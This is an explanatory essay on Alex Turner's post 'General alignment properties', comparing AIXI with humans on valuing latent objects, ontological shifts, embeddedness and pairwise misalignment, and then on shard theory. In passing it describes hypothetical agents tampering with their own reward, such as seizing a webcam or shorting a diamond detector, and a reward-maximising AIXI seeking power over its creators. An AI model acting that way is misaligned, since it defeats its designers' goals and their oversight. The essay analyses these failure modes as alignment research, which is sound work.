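# Alex Turner's "general alignment properties" as a way of comparing agents

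## What the post proposes and which agents it compares

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial agents pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the debate in the field is about which goal an agent will end up with, but *General alignment properties* (2022), by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, is about other ways that agents can differ depending on how they are produced. It focuses on features that would matter to almost anyone trying to align an AI, whatever goal that person had in mind. One such feature is whether the agent can care about objects in the world or only about the signals that reach its sensors. Turner called these features general alignment properties, named four of them, and claimed that they differ greatly between AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, and human beings.

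Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Alex Turner*, a profile from the alignment research training programme MATS, credits Turner with proving theorems about when agents seek power and with helping to formulate shard theory, an account of how people acquire their values. Shard theory dates from early 2022, when Turner and Quintin Pope grew dissatisfied with what Turner calls the classical arguments about alignment. Those arguments focus on what an AI's goal will be, and Turner writes in the *Table of Contents* of a personal website that he has never heard a good reason for this focus.

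The post belongs to that effort. It appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 8 August 2022 and is the third of twelve in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues. It has an estimated reading time of one minute and drew a modest response. In April 2025 it had 51 points and two comments on LessWrong. In November 2025 it had the same two comments and a score of 26 on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research, where only two of the twelve posts scored lower. "Reward is not the optimization target", the fifth post in the series, had 88 comments and a score of 94 there at the time.

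### How AIXI chooses an action

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed the theory in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He wanted a definition of the problem of AI that would still make sense if computing power were unlimited. With unlimited computing power, a machine could easily play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but surviving in nature would not be trivial because nobody has written down what the problem is. Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that does as well as possible in a world it knows nothing about beforehand, as the definition of a solution.

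AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to some last cycle *m*. In each cycle AIXI outputs an action, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's history is the full record of actions and percepts so far.

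AIXI starts without knowing what environment it is in, so it takes every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program fits the history if, when it receives the actions AIXI has taken, it outputs exactly the percepts AIXI has received. Programs that fail this check drop out for good. Each program that survives gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight and short programs dominate. (The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s.) AIXI then works out how much future reward each action would bring on average across the surviving programs, and takes the best. In one line, the action in cycle *k* is

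$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the cycle. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and *q* is a program for it with length ℓ(*q*). The rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given stream of percepts in response to a given stream of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The "max" and "Σ" alternate to match the order of events. AIXI picks an action, averages over the percepts that might come back, picks the next action based on each possible percept, and so on to cycle *m*. Hutter compares this to minimax search in game-playing programs. Other presentations, including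 *Quantum AIXI* (2025), multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so more distant rewards count for less.

For example, suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so its probability is 0.8. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 under the longer program, the expected reward for pressing it would be 1.0, and AIXI would press it even though it gives nothing under the more likely program.

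AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXItl, but its running time grows as 2 to the power of *l*, where *l* limits the size of the programs it may use, which makes it far too slow to use directly. Theorists still use AIXI as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

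AIXI's claim to that title is open to dispute. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of *U*, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure of the same kind, and they concluded that their results undermine every optimality property then known for AIXI. This matters little for Turner's comparison, which needs AIXI to be a well-defined agent with known features, but not the best one.

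### A utility function in place of the reward

Turner's version of AIXI differs slightly from Hutter's in that it has a utility function, "perhaps over observation histories", instead of a reward signal. Such a function assigns a number to an entire history, and the agent acts to maximize the expected number. Hutter's reward-seeking agent is one case among many. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) get the usual reinforcement learner by defining the utility of a history as the discounted sum of its rewards. Other utility functions can ignore the rewards, or the environment can stop sending them.

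The idea was ten years old when Turner used it. A LessWrong author called Anja had already replaced AIXI's reward with a utility for every possible future history in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012). The mathematics took longer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, believe they are the first to define a general class of such agents rigorously. Part of their motive comes from alignment: an AIXI that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it, so it would be useful to have a slot into which a user could put some other goal. In simplified notation, their agent follows the policy

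$$\pi^{*} := \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\big[\,u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)\,\big]$$

A policy π assigns an action to every history the agent might have. The letter *e* stands for a percept, *u* for the utility function, and ξ for the weighted mixture of all hypotheses about the environment. The expectation 𝔼 is the average utility of the histories that would result if the agent followed π.

Some utility functions leave an agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that may press a button once and receives 1 − 1/*t* for doing so, where *t* is the time at which it presses. It ought to press eventually, but at any moment it would do better to wait one more step. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function *u* to be continuous, which means roughly that what happens very late in a history can change its utility only very slightly. Some hypotheses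 also stop making predictions at some point. We can interpret this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what follows, and the two interpretations can lead to different values for the same policy.

### Two ways of specifying an agent

Turner compares AIXI with the human genome. When AIXI is given a utility function and connected to an environment, the result is a particular policy. When a human genome is placed in an embryo in our world, the result is eventually a person, who also has a policy. Turner's comparison treats both as agent-specification procedures, meaning that, together with their surroundings, they determine which agent results. Although the two look nothing alike, we can ask what sort of agent each one produces.

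"Settles" needs some qualification for AIXI, because two actions may have exactly the same expected utility, and the formula does not choose between them. In a footnote, Turner assumes that AIXI picks at random among tied actions. The rule for ties usually matters little, but Leike and Hutter built a case in which it determines everything the agent does. Take an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of *m* steps. Their machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as a mask, which flips some of the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. All masks are equally long and so carry equal weight, and averaged over all of them, the agent's actions make no difference to what it can expect to perceive. Every action therefore ties with every other for the agent's whole life. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, but it shows that a utility function and an environment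 fix AIXI's policy only once someone has also chosen the machine and a rule for ties.

The environment also plays a different role in the two cases. AIXI's policy covers every possible history before the agent interacts with any environment, so the environment only determines which histories occur. A genome's surroundings help to build the person. I think this makes the analogy loose but isn't a flaw in the argument, since Turner is interested in the agents that result.

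### What makes a property general

Turner calls an alignment property general if it is "interesting to a range of real-world agents" working on the alignment problem. Turner's definition on the idea's LessWrong tag page is nearly the same, with "principals" in place of "real-world agents". A principal is the person or group whose intended goal the AI is supposed to have.

Turner gives valuing chairs as an example of a property that does not count as a general alignment property, because it concerns what one particular agent cares about. Suppose one principal wants an AI to protect coral reefs and another wants one to manufacture diamonds. If they hear that a design yields agents that value chairs, they learn only that the design has the wrong goal for them, though a furniture maker might welcome it.

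Suppose one principal wants a healthy reef and another wants diamonds, and someone tells them both that a design yields agents that value things in the world and not only their own observations. Both need to know this, because an agent that cares only about its observations might satisfy the first with a faked video feed of a healthy reef and the second with a sensor that falsely indicates diamonds. The same would hold for many other goals, so this counts as a general alignment property.

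A standard way of measuring alignment shows by contrast what is unusual here. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility function and the designer's:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|u_{\text{designer}}-u_{\text{agent}}|\,\big]$$

The measure averages the gap between the two functions over the histories that the agent's actual behaviour produces, after rescaling both so that the choice of units makes no difference. Computing it requires a designer's goal, and the reef protector and the diamond maker would get different numbers for the same agent. No designer's goal is needed to ask whether an agent values anything beyond its observations.

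The test is informal, and Turner does not say how wide "a range" has to be. A principal who wanted only a high reading on a meter would not care whether the agent valued what the meter measures. "Interesting" is also a weaker standard than "good". An agent that values real chairs, and would keep valuing them through any revolution in physics, does well on two of Turner's properties but is no use to a principal who wants to protect reefs.

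The four properties are these:

- Valuing latent objects: the agent cares for their own sake about things that it infers from its observations, such as dogs, and not only about the observations.
- Navigating ontological shifts: the agent keeps its goals when the basic terms of its picture of the world change, as a child does on learning that animals consist of cells.
- Reflective reasoning, or embeddedness: the agent can think sensibly about itself as a part of the world, which the world can alter.
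- Pairwise misalignment: how badly one agent would fare, by its own values, if an agent from a slightly different version of the same procedure decided the outcome.

The tag page lists only the first three properties, phrased as questions about an AI. The post compares AIXI, or a variant of it, with human beings on those three. Turner does not compare them on pairwise misalignment and promises a separate post on it. He also does not assess trained neural networks, the systems that alignment researchers mostly have to deal with.

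## The four properties, with AIXI set against humans

### Valuing latent objects

When a dog walks past, light reaches the eye and the brain infers the dog, so the dog is a latent object. According to TurnTrout, people generally care about dogs, while AIXI cares only about its observations. This is true of AIXI by construction, because its utility function scores only histories of actions and percepts. AIXI might feed a dog, but only if that led to percepts it values.

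This is hard to fix by giving AIXI a utility function about things in the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains why with the example of diamonds. The amount of diamond is easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and a programmer knows the meaning only of their inputs and outputs. If AIXI has a webcam, the output bits are predictions of the webcam's signal. One of the programs may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but nobody knows the model's format, and there is no general rule for finding the amount of diamond in a program. A program might even predict the webcam's signal by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and works out the next bits. If AIXI were instead made to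 value pictures of diamonds, it could build a machine that seizes the webcam and shows it such pictures.

Humans do not always fit their side of the contrast. People who drink diet cola want the taste and do not mind the missing sugar. But few dog owners would trade their dog for a perfect illusion of one. Diamonds are a less convincing example. When Turner used them in a companion post, a commenter objected that nobody values diamonds as defined by their chemistry, and that people want them as scarce symbols of wealth. Turner replied that he had noticed a weak attraction to acquiring diamonds when he introspected, but someone who wanted only the symbol would feel that too.

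Another commenter on the companion post thought that model-based agents, which plan with an explicit model of the world, come to value real objects almost automatically. If the model has an entry for dogs, the agent's goal can refer to that entry. Someone replied asking for a reference and doubted that anyone knows how to make such an agent fill the world with diamonds, even with unlimited computing power. Both may be right, since it is easier to build an agent that values something in its model than one that values a thing chosen in advance. Turner made the same distinction in that discussion, expecting the agents we train to care about some parts of reality by default and seeing the challenge as getting them to care about specific ones. If so, AIXI differs on this property from most agents, not only from people.

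*Ontology identification*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the Arbital article, suggests that a programmer might choose the valued thing in advance by restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language in which causes are visible, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe the world as variables that influence one another over time. The programmer could then tell the agent to value whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Even this might fail, because the best network might only simulate another program that simulates the world.

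### Navigating ontological shifts

An agent that values things in its model has a problem, called an ontological crisis, when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the standard treatment. Suppose an agent learns classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can no longer work out how good a given state is.

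De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. If *U* assigns utilities to the states of the old model and φ maps each new state to an old one, or to a probability distribution over old ones, the new utility function is

$$U_{\text{new}} = U\circ\phi$$

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the old model's two inner positions. The agent therefore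 still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is too slow for large models.

AIXI never faces such a crisis. The set of possible percepts stays the same whatever theory explains them, so a utility function over percepts never needs translation. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

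To show the crisis in an agent like AIXI, Turner describes latent-diamond-AIXI, or LDAIXI. Its utility function takes the 50 most probable hypotheses, each of which is a program, searches their working memory for diamonds represented as atoms, and returns the amount it finds. This assumes that the function can recognize atoms in an arbitrary program, which Arbital considers an unsolved problem. Turner gives no numbers, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose LDAIXI is choosing between policy A, which yields 10 units of diamond under every atomic hypothesis, and policy B, which yields 4. Non-atomic hypotheses contribute nothing, because the scan finds no atoms in them.

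| Probability of atomic hypotheses in the top 50 | Expected diamond, policy A | Expected diamond, policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | A |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000004 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In the second row, a single atomic hypothesis remains, with a probability of one in a million. It still determines the choice, because LDAIXI picks the policy with the higher total, however small the totals are. LDAIXI would choose policy A even if, under the quantum theory it now believes almost completely, policy B would produce a thousand units of what we call diamond and policy A would produce none. In the third row, the last atomic hypothesis has dropped out of the top 50, so every policy scores zero and LDAIXI picks at random. Turner notes that nothing has gone wrong from LDAIXI's own point of view, since it has updated on its evidence and still takes optimal actions.

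The tie in the last row depends on the cutoff at 50. An atomic universe can contain an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. A program describing such a universe fits all the evidence, so it would always keep some weight in full AIXI. AIXI-atomic, a related agent described on Arbital, can consider only atomic hypotheses, so it comes to believe in this computer. It then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the computer, and its effect on our universe is not obvious. This failure seems more basic than the tie because raising the cutoff does not remove it.

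We would like the agent to decide that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem without even a candidate formula. That claim is slightly too strong given de Blanc's mapping, but his method covers only small models with a finite number of states.

A commenter on Turner's post suggested a different repair. People value sweet things because they have a sweetness detector with a reward attached, and the detector stays the same when their understanding of sugar changes. LDAIXI could likewise get its reward from one or more diamond detectors. The reply was that LDAIXI has no credit assignment, the process by which reward shapes what a person comes to value. Hutter's "reward" is only a quantity that AIXI's formula adds up.

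The detector solves the problem of new physics because its signal is a percept, and AIXI has no ontological crises for the same reason. But the agent now values the reading. If the detector shows 10 when there are 10 units of diamond and 1,000 when someone shorts its wires, the agent will short the wires if it can. Adding detectors makes this harder, but the agent still values the readings. LDAIXI values diamonds but loses track of them when its physics changes, while the agent with a detector keeps its goal but no longer values diamonds, so each has only one of the first two properties.

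People seem to have both. The physicists in Turner's other example, like the child who learns about cells, do not stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics. One reason may be that these discoveries leave the old concepts in place. Arbital suggests that a realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. A physicist with such a model keeps the concept of a friend and adds a level beneath it. LDAIXI can find value at only one level, so it faces a harder test than the physicist.

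Humans do not always pass even the easier test. Eleven years before Turner's post, De Blanc observed that humans have ontological crises too, and proposed studying how they resolve them. Arbital's example is the despair some people feel at the thought that the universe is nothing but atoms, because they can find no place in it for love or persons. Another example is the moral status of chimpanzees. Once we learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to care about a creature with only some of them. Physics does not settle this, just as it does not settle whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, as carbon.

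A commenter on the companion post argued that people only partly keep their values and afterwards describe whatever survived as their "true values". His example was contraception. People used to value both having children and enjoying sex, and contraception let them keep the second without the first. He said most people now see this as faithful to their original values, but a survey taken before contraception would have had mixed results. He also likened the change to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Turner disagreed, because the two desires probably came from different kinds of past reinforcement and no wireheading was involved. He wanted to find out what makes people good at handling such shifts, without copying how they do it. The commenter worried that whatever makes people good at this depends on evolution and experience in our world, and would not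 work far beyond it.

Chimpanzees fit the objection better than contraception, which changed what people could do but not the basic terms of their world. Turner's own examples are easy cases, in which nobody doubts that the friend or the animal is the same one as before. In hard cases, we cannot tell whether people kept a value or relabelled it unless we know what they valued beforehand, and often they had never considered the question.

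### Reflection and embeddedness

In Turner's modest examples of human self-knowledge, people learn that anger makes them more likely to be mean to those around them, and that taking cocaine now makes them more likely to take it again. In both cases, something that happens to a person changes how they will choose later. AIXI's formula cannot represent such a change. Its hypotheses predict only what follows an action, and the formula assumes that AIXI will take the best available action in every later cycle.

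Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug gives a reward of 5 now but makes the agent take it in each of the next ten cycles, for a reward of −2 each time. The total is −15, so the agent should refuse. AIXI accepts because it calculates that it can take the drug once and then stop, for a total of 5. It cannot represent a drug that changes which commands it chooses to send, though it can represent one that paralyses its limbs, since paralysis changes what happens after it sends a command. For the same reason, it cannot represent someone rewiring the computer it runs on in a way that changes its later choices.

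*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that believes it acts on the world from outside. It repeats a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to alter the player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a mathematical obstacle as well. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so AIXI does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

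All this supports Turner's claim about AIXI, but close relatives of AIXI do better. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own actions. Alongside its mixture ξ of hypotheses about the environment, it has a mixture ζ of hypotheses about its own policy, and it updates both as it acts. After history *h* it chooses

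$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI does not assume that its later choices will be the best ones. If its history shows that one dose of the drug leads to more, ζ will predict further doses and the agent can count their cost.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its own policy is among those it considers and it meets a condition they call "sensible off-policy". They conjecture that it meets this second condition except in some exotic cases. In experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting agent beat the AIXI-like one in three environments and matched it in two. However, Self-AIXI models its behaviour, not the machine that produces it. It can learn from experience that taking one dose tends to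 be followed by taking another, but it has no model of a body in which the drug acts on the brain.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change. They treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict both the same way. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent, joint AIXI, would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the right prediction, even in an environment where each percept merely copies the preceding action. They also prove that the agent learns every deterministic environment if we rescale its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one.

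The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes the failure, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in which the hypotheses have access to a special oracle. The oracle makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents like it. They call it an excellent approach to embeddedness, but consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and made the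 agent just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its universe. This accounts for the hardware, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions explains much about intelligence.

Turner's statement that AIXI "can't think straight" about its place in the world is therefore fair for AIXI as Hutter defined it, but does not apply to every idealized agent of this kind. For the comparison to hold, humans need only a little self-knowledge. Many people who know that cocaine is addictive take it anyway, but they can predict how it will affect their later choices.

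### Pairwise misalignment

For Turner's fourth property, the slight difference between the two procedures might be in the reward function, the utility function or the inductive biases, which are the kinds of solution that a learning system favours. Turner does not define a measure of how misaligned the resulting agents are with each other. One simple possibility, which is not Turner's, is

$$M(A\mid B)=\frac{u_A(w_A)-u_A(w_B)}{u_A(w_A)-u_A(w_0)}$$

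where *u*<sub>A</sub> is agent A's utility function, *w*<sub>A</sub> is the outcome if A decides, *w*<sub>B</sub> is the outcome if B decides, and *w*<sub>0</sub> is the outcome if neither does. A score of 0 means that A loses nothing when B decides. A score of 1 means that A does no better than if neither had decided, and a higher score means that A does worse.

Suppose one AIXI values camera images that consist entirely of one exact shade of red, and another values images of a neighbouring shade. The first gets 100 of its preferred images if it decides, and none if the second decides or neither does. The score is (100 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 1, even though their utility functions differ by only one shade. Suppose instead that the agents are two sisters with slightly different upbringings, and the elder rates the outcome at 100 if she decides, 80 if her sister does and 20 if neither does. The score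 is then (100 − 80)/(100 − 20) = 0.25.

These numbers illustrate the measure and are not evidence that people would score better than AIXI. An AIXI whose utility function gave partial credit for similar shades could score close to 0. People have no utility function that we can inspect, and we rarely see one person decide everything. As a commenter on the companion post pointed out, people mostly deal with others of roughly similar power, which may explain some of their good behaviour towards each other. It is also unclear which changes to a utility function and to a genome would count as equally small.

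The question is close to the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. One standard example is an AI that gets human values right except for variety, and gives people the same pleasant experience forever. Yudkowsky measures the loss by human values, while Turner asks about any two agents and measures the loss by their own values, so his question can also apply to two people. If a small error in values ruins almost everything, handing the whole future to someone with slightly different values should be nearly as bad as handing it to a machine.

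That depends partly on how the agent acts on its values. In an earlier discussion of Yudkowsky's claim, Turner argued that fragility measures sensitivity and means little until we say what changes and how the agent's values affect the world. An agent that pushes a flawed goal to the extreme may do far more damage than one that pursues the same goal mildly. Another participant preferred to ask which measure of distance between values makes them fragile, since two goals that look close to us may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world.

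In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope, Turner's co-author on shard theory, suggested why human-like agents might lose less. A person who copies a painting will reproduce its pixels less exactly than a machine that records the image. But the person may partly match features the machine misses completely, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, and one of these may turn out to be what matters. By analogy, someone whose values differ from ours might still give some weight to most of what we care about. The analogy is a reason to expect low scores between people, but it does not measure them.

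Turner does not appear to have written the promised post on the fourth property. In March 2026, the copy of the original post on his website still contained the promise but did not link to a sequel, and none of the nine later posts in the series has a title that refers to the subject.

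## Why start from humans, and how shard theory explains them

If people have alignment properties that AIXI lacks, researchers may learn more by asking how people acquired them than by trying to repair AIXI. Turner argued for this in the companion post about diamonds, published in July 2022, the month before the post on general alignment properties. He credits Pope with the habit behind the argument, of asking how people get past any given alignment problem.

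### The argument from existing minds

Turner was objecting to a step in Arbital's article on diamonds. The article starts from the aim of building an AI that cares about a simple object, and goes straight on to AIXI, Turing machines and utility functions. To Turner, this is like telling a friend that you have lost your phone and being asked whether you have checked one exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but you have no reason to start with that spot. His own starting point is people, and his argument has four premises:

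1. Some people care about real objects, such as diamonds or dogs.
2. Whatever exists has a causal explanation, so there is a true account of how these people came to care.
3. Nobody has ever seen an AIXI variant that values diamonds, so nothing guarantees that there is an account of how one could.
4. The first AI with general intelligence will form its values much more as a person does within a lifetime than as AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, would.

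The first three premises are hard to deny, but they show only that an explanation exists, and a bee's interest in flowers has an explanation too. The fourth premise makes the human explanation relevant to AI, and Turner states it as an expectation with little argument. Pope gave it some support on AXRP in 2023, when he struggled to name any alternative to deep learning as a way of producing an intelligent agent. His best suggestion was some approximation to AIXI, an approach he said barely existed. This makes AIXI a poor model of the AI we are likely to get, but a trained network could differ greatly from AIXI and still not form values as a person does.

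Turner also offers a thought experiment in which humans are represented as computers made of protein. A visiting alien says that its species solved alignment long ago by training these computers, perhaps with something like deep reinforcement learning and some crude rewards for things like sugar. It has forgotten the details and cannot promise that the method works for greater intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers. Turner thinks many alignment researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it. He concedes that the aliens, unlike evolution, gave some of their computers human values on purpose.

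One unimpressed commenter compared the post to an announcement that nuclear forces hold a wealth of untapped energy, which would be true, but the energy is untapped because nobody knows how to get at it. A defender replied that people had worked hard on nuclear energy, while hardly anyone in alignment had tried to study how human values form. Others thought that researchers had looked at the human mechanisms and decided they would not scale, for instance because people are kind mainly to those with similar power. Another defender answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of birds also works for aircraft. This is a fair point, but it shows only that a principle may scale further than the animal that uses it, and we still have to find the principle at work in humans.

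### The defence of idealized agents

The best defence of AIXI in the comments was that it is a useful simplification, which nobody expects real AI to look like. Computer scientists simplify in the same way when they study how difficult problems are. They imagine a machine with infinite memory and ignore constant factors, although no real computer is like that. Similarly, AIXItl lets us think about one narrow difficulty, how to point an agent at a concept inside a model we cannot read, without the other details of a real system.

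The commenter went further and argued that people do fit the framework as an easy case, as if someone had scanned AIXItl's programs for diamonds and the scan had happened to work. On this view, the problem might be trivial in the best case and very hard in the worst. People get by with a crude solution that works often enough, but alignment needs one that holds in the worst case.

Turner asked how anyone knew that the simplification was harmless, or that the problem had a compact solution when posed in terms of AIXI. He also denied that people are an example of successful scanning, because he did not think the genome contains circuitry that searches the brain for thoughts of diamonds and rewards them.

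The comparison with complexity theory is weaker than it looks. Complexity theorists trust infinite machines partly because they can show that many different designs simulate one another with only a modest slowdown, so we can usually learn something about the rest from a result about one. No similar result connects AIXI's values with those of a trained network. We can still use AIXI to show that a kind of failure is possible, as Turner does with LDAIXI, but not to show how likely that failure is in a system that learns its values.

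After more discussion, Turner added a note narrowing the post's claim. He meant only that the Arbital article had jumped to AIXItl without giving enough evidence, not that there was no good reason to study it. He still found the approach unattractive for other reasons, but said the main point was how much evidence people provide. With that edit, the four premises are a reason to study people, but no longer a reason to ignore idealized agents.

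### Predictable values and chosen values

Turner had tried out the argument in June 2022, in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons why AI is likely to be lethal. In item 19, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to use rewards, loss functions and sensory inputs to point an AI at particular things in the world. Turner replied that the genome does the equivalent in humans millions of times a day. His comment contained the later post's examples of children who learn about cells and of physicists who still love their families.

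Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but thought Turner had gone too far in treating item 19 as solved. Kumar distinguished between producing a mind that cares about something, one that cares about something external, and one that cares about a specific external thing. He divided the last case into two versions, one in which there is a reliable link between the process that produces a mind and what that mind ends up caring about, and another in which a principal chooses what the mind will care about and succeeds in producing a mind that cares about it.

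Humans show that the way a mind develops can be reliably linked to what it comes to value. As Turner pointed out, parents do not wonder whether their child will grow up to care about dogs or about door hinges. But nobody chose dogs as something children should care about. If we treat evolution as the principal and the spread of genes as its goal, it failed, because people use contraception and few care about their genetic fitness as such. Kumar thought that alignment probably requires successfully instilling a chosen goal, which the human example does not demonstrate.

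Turner agreed in part. At first he was unsure why choosing mattered so much more than predicting. He then suggested that designers have to be able to steer the link, so that they can aim for dogs, rocks or cooperation with people. Kumar said this was what he meant. Turner also accepted that evolution had, strictly speaking, failed at alignment, but he thought whether it had partly succeeded was a more complicated question, and he left it open.

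Kumar's distinction limits what the argument from existing minds can prove. We can predict an eclipse without being able to move it. Similarly, the fact that people reliably come to love their families does not show that anyone could have made them love something else. Turner answers that if we understood how values form, we could learn to steer the process. He wanted a theory of value formation good enough to let him build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the process to get one that presses green buttons.

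### How shard theory explains a liking for juice

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner set out at length in September 2022, makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of the cortex's fine wiring starts out random and gets its structure through learning. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will experience next and correcting itself when it is wrong. The third is that the brain has an innate reward system that strengthens whatever thoughts and routines led to reward. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value apple juice.

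Suppose the genome builds a circuit that gives a reward when a hungry baby's taste buds detect sugar. The circuit contains no concept of juice. One day the baby happens to grab a juice pouch and drink, and the circuit gives a reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that led to the drink. At this stage, the baby has only a reflex that makes her more likely to reach for a pouch in the middle of her visual field.

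Credit assignment can start out very crude. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) suggests a rule that strengthens every computation that was active in the brain in the last 30 seconds but wasn't active just before that. This rule also strengthens many irrelevant twitches, but they fade because, unlike reaching for the pouch, they do not reliably lead to more sugar.

Meanwhile, the baby has been learning about objects through prediction, and she comes to represent juice that is out of sight. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch that was behind her, grabs it and drinks. Credit assignment now also makes her more likely to turn round when her model places juice behind her. After many such episodes, she has a family of routines that refer to her concept of juice and steer her towards juice. Pope and Turner call this family a juice-shard. Once she can plan, the shard "bids" for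 plans that her model predicts will end in juice, and other shards bid for other things. Pope and Turner think most shards are about as sophisticated as a thermostat.

A shard is most active in situations like those in which it formed. Pope and Turner use this to explain why someone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a drowning child in front of them may not give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. Most of the rewards that taught people to help children came when the child was in front of them. It would also explain why people on a diet avoid the sweets aisle. An agent with one fixed utility function would simply decide whether to buy sweets, but a person may stay away because they know that seeing sweets will activate a shard that conflicts with their other shards.

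Shard theory explains the first of Turner's four properties, valuing latent objects, by looking at which computations credit assignment strengthens. The computations that led to the drink involved the concept of juice but not the thought "this will set off my sugar circuit", so credit assignment could not strengthen that thought. Suppose an ordinary week brings five pouches of juice and 5 units of reward, while a wire in the brain would bring no juice and 1,000 units. An agent that maximized reward would choose the wire, but the juice-shard steers toward the ordinary week. Pope and Turner allow that some people also form shards around pleasure itself, so the theory does not rule out wanting the wire.

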